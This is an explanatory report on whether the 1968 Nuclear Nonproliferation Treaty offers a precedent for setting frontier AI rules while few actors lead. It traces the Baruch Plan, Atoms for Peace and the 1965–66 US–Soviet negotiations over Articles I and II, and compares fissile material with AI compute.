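# The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a precedent for setting AI rules while few actors lead

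## The Nonproliferation Treaty and the argument for setting AI rules early

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), is an international agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five above; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined; and North Korea, which joined and later announced its withdrawal.

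Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about artificial intelligence (AI). One possible lesson is that the few states and companies that can now build the most capable AI models should settle the rules before others catch up. In the 1960s a handful of states had the bomb, two of them dominated the negotiations, and the treaty they shaped is still in force. Whether this lesson applies to AI depends partly on what a country needs to make a bomb and what a company needs to make a leading AI model.

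### Why fissile material is the hard part of a bomb

In *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress, divided making a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the fissile material, building a device around it, and fitting the device to an aircraft, missile or other vehicle. It judged the first stage the most difficult. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a self-sustaining chain reaction.

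Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them takes large and expensive plants. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 2 and 5 percent. Weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 percent, and a first-generation bomb needs about 25 kilograms of it, according to the NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security. The other bomb material, plutonium-239, forms in a reactor from some of the uranium-238 in the fuel. A reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium chemically from the used fuel.

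Designing the weapon is easier. The basic principles have been public for decades, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a competent designer could be confident a simple fission bomb would work without testing it. Governments therefore concentrate on the material, because they can inspect a plant and account for what goes in and out but cannot withdraw knowledge that is already public.

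Civilian industry complicates the task because it uses much of the same equipment. Many commercial enrichment plants could produce enough uranium for hundreds of weapons a year if they were rearranged for higher enrichment. This is why the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. Its accounting, monitoring and inspections are called safeguards.

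### What the treaty contains

The full text, which the UN's disarmament office publishes as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, runs to eleven short articles. The main ones are these:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
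- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and no party supplies such states with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply.
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it promise to do so.
- Article VI: all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.
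- Article VIII: parties may amend the treaty, but only with the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in it, and may meet every five years to review how it is working.
- Article IX: any state may join, and the 1967 cut-off date decides which class it joins.
- Article X: a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and after 25 years the parties decide how long the treaty continues.

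In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Its obligations are unequal, because only states without nuclear weapons must admit inspectors and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated Articles I and II, and the states that were to forgo nuclear weapons bargained hard over much of the rest.

### Frontier AI, model weights and compute

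Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The final numbers, called the model weights, can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware and software can run the model. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

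Training and running a model both use computing power, or compute, which analysts count in arithmetic operations or in chips. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised by Inside Privacy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

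Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Of the AI compute added since 2022, about 72 percent went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Compute is the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear weapons, made the comparison in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. He pointed out that outsiders can locate and observe large clusters of servers but struggle to tell what the servers are doing. Another difference is that every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas one training run produces a file that can be copied like any other.

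Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead as of December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on an index built from nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest, at 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both at 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47, according to the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?").

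The United States is ahead on every measure cited here, but the size of its lead depends a good deal on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and 祁 notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones. The state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at only about 3 percent that same month. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models.

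Many companies compete behind the leaders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only a few actors hold the dangerous capability.
2. A few actors can agree on rules more easily than many could.
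3. Rules set at that stage outlast the lead of the actors who set them.
4. Therefore governments should set rules for frontier AI now, while only a few actors can build it.

In the 1960s few states had nuclear weapons, but far more could have built them. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected eight more nuclear-armed states within a decade. The treaty was written for those countries, and it could work on them because there was a line between being able to build a bomb and having built one, which most capable states had not crossed. The equivalent for AI would be a line that most capable actors have yet to cross and that outsiders can recognise, but nobody has agreed on one. The number of AI actors also depends on which models are counted. Three companies make the best models, but between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months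 behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If a dangerous ability appears in the most advanced models, it could be available for download within the year unless developers stop publishing the weights of models that capable.

Having few actors is also not enough to produce agreement. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its plan for international control still failed. Hatz reports that the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. The superpowers also needed other countries to join, because the treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. France and China,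 two of the five nuclear powers, stayed out at first.

A similar agreement on AI would require Washington and Beijing to fear the spread or unchecked growth of the technology more than they fear falling behind each other. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, simply assumes that the signatories would rate the danger as highly as governments rated nuclear war in the 1960s. That is a large assumption, and China, as the runner-up, has an obvious reason to see a freeze the way Moscow saw the American plan. This time companies also hold the technology, so each government would have to bind its own industry before other countries could put much trust in its promise.

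The treaty has clearly lasted, but it is a useful precedent only if it helped restrain countries from building nuclear weapons, rather than merely recording promises to forgo something they did not want. Robichaud's history in Asterisk complicates the arguments both for and against the precedent. He compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier, and credits much of its later strength to the controls that governments added after India's nuclear test in 1974. He concludes that weak first rules are no reason to despair. But his account also implies that much of what lasted came after the period when few states had the bomb.

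The technology a treaty controls also has to change slowly. A nuclear weapon is much the same object now as in 1968, and Article II has needed no updating. The frontier of AI moves every few months. A treaty could cap the compute used to train a model, the kind of limit Finke considers, but he expects models under such a cap to keep improving through better data and algorithms. The same cap would therefore allow more capable models each year. Parties would have to keep lowering it, and the NPT's amendment rule is a poor model for that because it gives every nuclear-weapon state a veto.

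The argument for setting rules now also requires that governments already know enough to write rules worth keeping. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is difficult to change. The NPT's negotiators largely avoided this dilemma because they acted before the bomb had spread widely but had more than twenty years of evidence about what it did and which materials mattered. AI is spreading while the technology is still advancing. Robichaud thought in 2023 that AI was where nuclear science had been in the 1930s, with no consensus on which activities were unsafe.

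### Norms, legal obligations and enforced controls

The word "rules" in this argument covers norms, legal obligations and enforced controls. A norm is a shared expectation about behavior whose main penalty is disapproval. A legal obligation is a legally binding promise, so others can point to a breach and demand a remedy. An enforced control makes the forbidden act harder or punishes it.

Norms can work without law for a time. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Vermeer recounts that university and industry laboratories observed the pause. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of the pressure behind it, since most governments have come to see little use for them.

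Article II of the NPT is a legal obligation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws the usual distinction between the treaty, which contains the commitments, and the IAEA, which verifies that states comply with them. Verification does not guarantee prevention, however. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a state could build up a stock of weapon material under inspection, then leave the treaty and declare that the stock was no one else's concern. Finke argues that if signatories to an AI agreement cannot physically stop one another from breaking it, they comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

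Enforced controls often exist outside the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's test, coordinates limits on sales of nuclear technology that go beyond what the NPT requires. Controls can also exist with little support from a norm, but they fare badly. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software for about two decades. According to Vermeer, business and academia stopped accepting the reasons for the restrictions, determined users got strong encryption anyway, and the government largely dismantled the restrictions within a few years of a critical 1996 report.

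Some AI proposals keep these functions apart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats national regulation, an international agency and an agreement on chips separately. The distinction matters for timing because having few actors helps with some rules much more than with others. A few suppliers can restrict exports without asking the buyers, so enforced controls are the easiest rules to set while few actors lead. They are also the most vulnerable when that lead ends, because buyers learn to make the goods themselves. Gul reports that Meituan trained the model it released in June 2026 entirely on Chinese chips. A norm or a legal obligation can survive after other countries catch up, but it needs their consent.

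## 1945–1964: From the failed plan for international control to the fear of many nuclear states

In 1945 only the United States had the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed its wartime weapons research, had warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They thought only an international agreement could protect the country from an arms race with much bigger bombs. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, traces the first American plan for international control to their advice.

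### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the State Department received the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for international control that was largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's chosen negotiator, revised the plan and presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. It would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made fissile material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could still operate research reactors and do other low-risk work under licence.

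International ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could run enrichment plants, any plant in other hands would be a violation, and inspectors would need only to find it, without having to work out what it was for. Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in nuclear research, because otherwise its staff might fail to recognise misuse. He expected new discoveries to shift the boundary between dangerous and harmless work, and asked that it be constantly re-examined.

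The Authority would own plants in many countries, and Baruch estimated that a government that seized one could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment therefore had to be quick and certain. But under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto penalties, even against itself, so Baruch insisted that no country should have a veto over punishment for breaking this agreement. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had not called for this, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005).

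The steps were to come in this order:

1. Governments would agree on a charter for the Authority and ratify it. Until then the United States would release only the information they needed to understand the plan.
2. The Authority would take control in stages, and the United States would hand over more information and more of its own nuclear activities at each stage.
3. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy.

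### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946 but was working hard to build one. Baruch asked it to stop that work, admit foreign managers to its mines and plants, and give up its veto while the United States still had its weapons. Even after the last American bomb was gone, only American scientists would have had experience building one.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing that a ban on atomic weapons come first. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a way to keep the US atomic monopoly.

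The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on papers from Stalin's archive to describe how Moscow handled the talks. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that its position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Molotov got Stalin's approval to offer permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center cautions against taking this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had known that Truman would not give up the American one.

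The United States was hardly more flexible. It was bringing its troops home quickly and saw the Soviet army as a threat to Europe. It refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 it had failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Only months earlier, according to Robichaud in Asterisk, American intelligence had estimated that the most likely date was mid-1953.

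The United States might have met some of Moscow's objections by conceding the veto or offering to destroy its bombs earlier. But Stalin's programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan, and a country that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept rules that would stop it.

### Atoms for Peace and the spread of civilian technology

The United States also tried secrecy and stopped sharing weapons information even with Britain, its wartime partner. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course with a speech to the UN that became known as Atoms for Peace. He proposed sharing nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research under the supervision of an international agency. That agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957.

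Atoms for Peace gave up Baruch's main idea by letting national governments own the reactors. Inspectors would check how governments used them, a job Baruch had hoped to spare his Authority. The plan was far easier to accept because no government had to surrender anything. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a Belfer Center report by an American task force, describes the guardrails against misuse as weak in practice.

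Meanwhile the technology spread quickly. Robichaud describes Atoms for Peace as an extension of American soft power, and says that nuclear trade helped many countries towards enrichment and reprocessing plants that could make bomb material. The Soviet Union likewise helped China's nuclear programme until the two countries fell out. Timerbaev (1999), a former Soviet diplomat who took part in many of the negotiations, says in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that both superpowers spread atomic technology for political and strategic ends, and that almost twenty years passed before the danger became obvious to most people.

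During those years a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the earliest. Sharing nuclear technology later made proliferation worse, but the NPT would also depend on it. The IAEA provided the treaty's inspectors, and civilian nuclear energy was part of what the treaty offered countries that went without the bomb.

### Ireland's resolutions at the United Nations

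The Western powers first proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in August 1957, as part of a large disarmament package. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither military alliance, made the spread of these weapons a separate issue. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, put a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly in 1958 but withdrew it for lack of Western support. He submitted new versions in each of the next three years.

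The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in a history of its work under President Johnson, says Washington was cool towards the idea. Officials feared that an agreement would interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements or that the Soviet Union would evade it. The United States supported the 1959 resolution reluctantly, mostly on procedural grounds. In 1960 it and most of its NATO allies withheld their support, but Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted in favour, as did the Soviet Union and the neutral countries.

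The 1961 version, which the General Assembly approved unanimously, called on all states, especially those with nuclear weapons, to seek an agreement. Under it, nuclear states would promise not to give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. Other states would promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire control over them. Articles I and II of the NPT have the same basic structure, so the outline of the central bargain came from a small country rather than from either of the leaders.

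Both superpowers could vote for the resolution because they understood the word "control" differently. Washington believed it could still station nuclear weapons in allied countries, and even set up a shared NATO nuclear force, so long as no ally gained control of the weapons. Moscow wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons altogether. The resolution left this difference unsettled and was not binding, so governments still had to negotiate a treaty.

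### The forecasts of 1963

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power. In 1963, McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study that forecast eight more by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could soon follow because the cost of building nuclear weapons might fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was then.

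Kennedy made the warning public in March 1963, when he told a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. McNamara's eight potential nuclear states, added to the four existing ones, would have made only twelve by 1973, so Kennedy was presumably also counting states that would follow once costs fell.

Such predictions were common at the time. Robichaud cites a review by the scholar Moeed Yusuf of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, which found that an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies treated further spread as inevitable. Forecasters mostly looked at what countries were able to build. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it had the physical ability. Only three countries had one when he wrote, which was little evidence for a general rule. Far fewer states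 went on to build the bomb than Kennedy feared.

The forecasts still changed how American leaders saw the problem. In 1946 they had worried mainly about a Soviet bomb. By 1963 they also worried that neutral countries and America's own allies might build bombs, and the Soviet Union had reasons to worry about some of the same countries, above all West Germany.

### The hotline and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, brought the superpowers close to war. Messages between their leaders took hours to get through. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. The agreement did not limit anyone's weapons.

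A ban on nuclear tests was more difficult. Negotiators had been working on one since 1958 and kept returning to the problem of underground explosions, because instruments could not always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. After the Cuban crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the United States wanted more.

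The American military distrusted a complete ban on nuclear tests, even with inspections. In February 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned in a memorandum (since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian) that a country could test weapons in the low kiloton range without fear of detection, and that explosions below three kilotons were enough to study most of the important science. That July they repeated in *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) that a complete ban would be incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site inspections.

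Khrushchev broke the deadlock on 2 July 1963 by proposing to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree how to verify. The three signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and so dealt with radioactive fallout (National Security Archive, 2003), but all three powers could go on developing weapons by testing underground.

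The Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to stop the spread of the bomb. France and China refused to sign. Non-nuclear countries that signed could no longer test in the easiest places, but they could still test underground, and a simple fission bomb might not need a test at all. Still, the negotiations were useful practice and showed that the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude a nuclear agreement without waiting for France and China. The treaty also had a withdrawal clause. In April 1965, American officials decided that a nonproliferation agreement should have a similar one, which is still in Article X of the NPT.

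### China's test and the argument in Washington

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The US government had expected the test, and a month earlier President Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike, according to a White House record that the National Security Archive helped to declassify. They had not agreed on what to do about other countries that might develop nuclear weapons after China.

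The argument had been going on all year. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had created in 1961, wanted to push harder for a nonproliferation agreement. In August its director, William Foster, warned that a Chinese test might lead to 10 nuclear powers and later 20. *Draft Position Paper*, an American policy paper from that month that the Office of the Historian has since published, counted at least three or four more states that could already decide to build nuclear weapons and be confident of succeeding.

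The State Department and the Joint Chiefs resisted. State Department officials agreed that the coming test made action more urgent, but they were committed to the shared NATO force and thought that making promises to Moscow about it would damage relations with West Germany and gain nothing. The Joint Chiefs did not want to bypass NATO allies to negotiate with the Soviet Union, and they doubted that any agreement would work without China. Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, had already replied to that objection in June, saying that China would not sign, so insisting on its signature meant giving up on a treaty.

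At a meeting on 23 November, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked whether the United States should go on opposing the spread of nuclear weapons at all. He did not see why America should have to be the one to use nuclear weapons against China, and he suggested that it might sometimes be better for Japan and India to have their own. McNamara doubted that either country would ever have a suitable deterrent. But he also asked whether a nonproliferation policy meant an automatic security guarantee for every country, which would be a major change. A threatened country that gives up the bomb needs some other protection. Rusk agreed in the end that the policy should continue.

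Later accounts simplify this dispute. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) that the State Department was urging the White House to arm allies such as West Germany and Japan, while the Pentagon and the disarmament agency opposed the idea. The agency had no reason to flatter its opponents, yet its own history records that Rusk raised the possibility, but not that his department campaigned for it. The history also shows that the Pentagon was divided. In December, McNamara supported stronger efforts to negotiate an agreement, while the Joint Chiefs objected to them.

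### The Gilpatric Committee

In November 1964 Johnson asked ten men from outside the administration to advise him. Roswell Gilpatric, who had recently left his post as McNamara's deputy, chaired the group. The members included Allen Dulles, a former director of the CIA, and two scientists with long experience of weapons policy, George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York. Their files contain *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), in which Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, argued that general arms control measures and occasional pressure were not enough, and that Washington should find out what was driving the decision in each capital and act on that.

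The group, officially the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, was divided at first but became unanimous. On 21 January 1965 it reported that any new nuclear force, even a friendly country's, would endanger the United States. It expected an Indian or Japanese bomb to prompt similar decisions in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, even though such a bomb might look like a useful counterweight to China's. It thought that Germany and other European countries could then hardly be expected to hold back, and warned that a surge of new weapons programmes might begin within months.

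The committee recommended a worldwide treaty, along with pressure on particular countries and inducements for them. India, for example, might receive a promise of American action if another country attacked it with nuclear weapons, help with prestigious scientific projects, and support for a larger role at the UN. If India decided to build the bomb instead, Washington should reconsider its economic and military aid. The committee proposed continuing American assurances to Israel against being overrun by Egypt, but withdrawing them if Israel developed nuclear weapons.

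The committee also asked the United States to change its own behaviour. It thought other countries were unlikely to go without the bomb forever if the superpowers continued their arms race. It proposed a complete test ban, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and cuts of perhaps 30 percent in missiles and bombers. Its most awkward recommendation for the State Department was that work on a nonproliferation treaty should not wait for a decision on the shared NATO force.

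Johnson did not adopt the report as policy. On the day he received it, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would be no public discussion for the time being, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In his *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee* (1965), Johnson thanked the members but disclosed none of their conclusions. He never formally issued the presidential order that officials had drafted to carry out the recommendations.

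Krepon nonetheless credits the committee with ideas that led to the NPT, and the historian Francis Gavin, in an article that the Belfer Center summarises, argues that it helped to transform American policy. Its direct effect is harder to see, because much of what it proposed had been in the disarmament agency's papers for months. It probably contributed mainly by giving those ideas the backing of men whom the president could not dismiss as enthusiasts for disarmament. Nonproliferation now had a stronger claim on his attention but was not yet his first priority. In April 1965 his senior advisers still supported the shared NATO force, even though Gromyko, by then foreign minister, had told Rusk the previous December that Moscow would regard it in any form as a hostile act.

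## 1964–1967: How Washington and Moscow agreed to bar the transfer of weapons

By early 1965 both superpowers had voted for Ireland's resolution and said they wanted a treaty, but they still disagreed about the shared NATO force known as the Multilateral Force. This dispute led to Articles I and II of the NPT, which cover transferring and acquiring nuclear weapons.

### The Multilateral Force

NATO countries already had a part in handling American nuclear weapons. In December 1957 they agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe, as Alberque (2017) recounts in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. Under this arrangement, known as nuclear sharing, the United States kept custody of the warheads and only its president could release them, but allied forces could own and train on the aircraft and missiles that would carry them in a war.

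The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Many Europeans began to doubt that the United States would defend them if Soviet missiles could hit American territory, and some governments considered building their own bombs, according to a Russian history by Selezneva, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. In December 1960 Washington responded by proposing the Multilateral Force. NATO would receive five American submarines with nuclear missiles, and coded locks would leave the decision to fire with the American president. In 1963 Kennedy switched the plan to surface ships with multinational crews.

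American officials intended the fleet to prevent proliferation by giving West Germany a larger voice in nuclear decisions, tying it to NATO and leaving it with less reason to build a bomb. West Germany was the only strong supporter of the plan. France opposed it, and Britain grew uneasy about it. The Pentagon thought the extra missiles were redundant and preferred to consult the allies about nuclear planning.

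The Soviet Union did not believe the American veto would last. In April 1963 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would begin by trying to replace unanimous decisions with majority voting. Soviet officials also objected that German sailors on the ships would have access to the missiles.

Moscow also had to satisfy its allies. In October 1963 Khrushchev told them he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces explicitly. A few weeks later Gromyko told Kennedy and Rusk that the Soviet Union would sign if the United States dropped the proposed multilateral fleet. After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, the allies pressed his successors to take a harder line.

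By then the plan was in trouble within NATO. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, had said publicly that Bonn and Washington might share weapons if the other allies could not agree. In December 1964 Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and leaked the classified instruction to a newspaper so that Moscow would know. Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would combine British bombers and submarines with American submarines and some jointly owned ships. Johnson thought it unworkable. In mid-1965 McNamara suggested a committee where allies could discuss nuclear planning. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of shared ships.

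### The two drafts of 1965

The United States had first shown Moscow a short draft treaty in April 1963, with a separate statement that would have preserved the right to create a multilateral force. At that meeting Rusk spoke of a "genuine common interest", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 12, between Rusk and Dobrynin*. Dobrynin rejected the idea of shared forces. A paper from the Office of the Historian shows that in August 1964 American officials considered putting their assurances about the multilateral force in a letter instead, so that Moscow could accept the treaty without seeming to endorse the force.

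On 17 August 1965 the United States submitted a full draft to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, the disarmament committee in Geneva that it co-chaired with the Soviet Union. The draft prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear state", directly or through an alliance. It also prohibited any other action that would increase the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". This wording would have allowed a nuclear-armed NATO fleet as long as the United States kept a veto over firing the weapons.

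The Soviet draft of 24 September defined the forbidden act much more broadly. Non-nuclear states could not have "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". A German share in a NATO fleet would have broken that rule even if Germany could never fire the fleet's weapons.

Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff worried that the Soviet wording would also outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. But he suggested in October 1965 that Moscow might drop that wording if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force. The final agreement was close to the exchange he described.

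Soviet intentions were hard to read. Dobrynin told Rusk that the draft was aimed only at proliferation, and the accompanying explanatory statement mentioned the proposed fleets but not NATO's existing deployments. Yet a Soviet resolution at the UN that October would have prohibited giving non-nuclear states any part in the "emplacement" of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly set aside both superpowers' resolutions and adopted one from the non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which called for a treaty without loopholes and which each superpower then quoted to the other.

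Washington and Moscow also disagreed about verification. Soviet diplomats thought the two countries' intelligence agencies could check compliance. Rusk replied that this would be unequal, because 97 percent of what Moscow needed to know about the United States was public, American officials leaked another 2 percent, and Soviet spies supplied the rest. Articles I and II included no inspections to check whether the superpowers kept their own promises. Inspections of other states, under Article III, took until 1968 to settle.

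### The talks of 1966

In January 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to Johnson asking what NATO was planning. Johnson replied that proliferation meant a non-nuclear country acquiring its own nuclear weapons, or gaining the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear country's agreement. He would not sign anything that stopped allies from taking part in their own defence in other ways. In April he told his departments to work on allied participation in nuclear planning and to leave out shared forces. In June Dobrynin told Foster, the disarmament agency's director, that the Soviet Union was not concerned about NATO's present arrangements.

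Rusk and Gromyko discussed the matter in New York that September. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1966), Gromyko asked on 22 September whether the plans for shared fleets still existed. He said he would be satisfied if they no longer did and the treaty prohibited both direct and indirect transfer. The next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany, which angered Rusk.

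They met again over dinner on 24 September. Their negotiators had produced three versions of Article I that afternoon, which Foster explained at the table, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening:

- One prohibited transfer *through* alliances. It left out the disputed terms "access" and "right to fire" but added "control over" weapons, at Soviet suggestion.
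- Another, from the Soviet side, prohibited transfer *to* alliances or groups of states. The Americans said that this matched their own law but would be politically unwise to write down.
- The last avoided naming alliances by prohibiting transfer "to any recipient whatsoever".

Gromyko disliked the last version, although its key phrase is now in the treaty. He said that it might appear to stop a country from transferring weapons to itself, and that it did not explicitly rule out a non-nuclear state having access to weapons through an alliance.

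Both men avoided questions that might have prevented an agreement. Rusk asked whether three American submarines already assigned to NATO would violate the treaty. Gromyko said he did not know, asked Rusk the same question, and added that this was not the time to discuss existing arrangements. He thought the treaty should state only what it prohibited, and he did not ask for it to cover consultation between allies. Rusk said that in a war "all bets were off". Alberque describes this as an agreement that the treaty would not apply in a general war, but the American record shows only that Gromyko called such matters political and moved on.

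A joint working group spent the next week on the wording. The Soviets dropped their proposed bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements and on access, training and the stationing of weapons on allied territory. The Americans accepted that the treaty would prohibit anything like the Multilateral Force. In Washington on 26 September, Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

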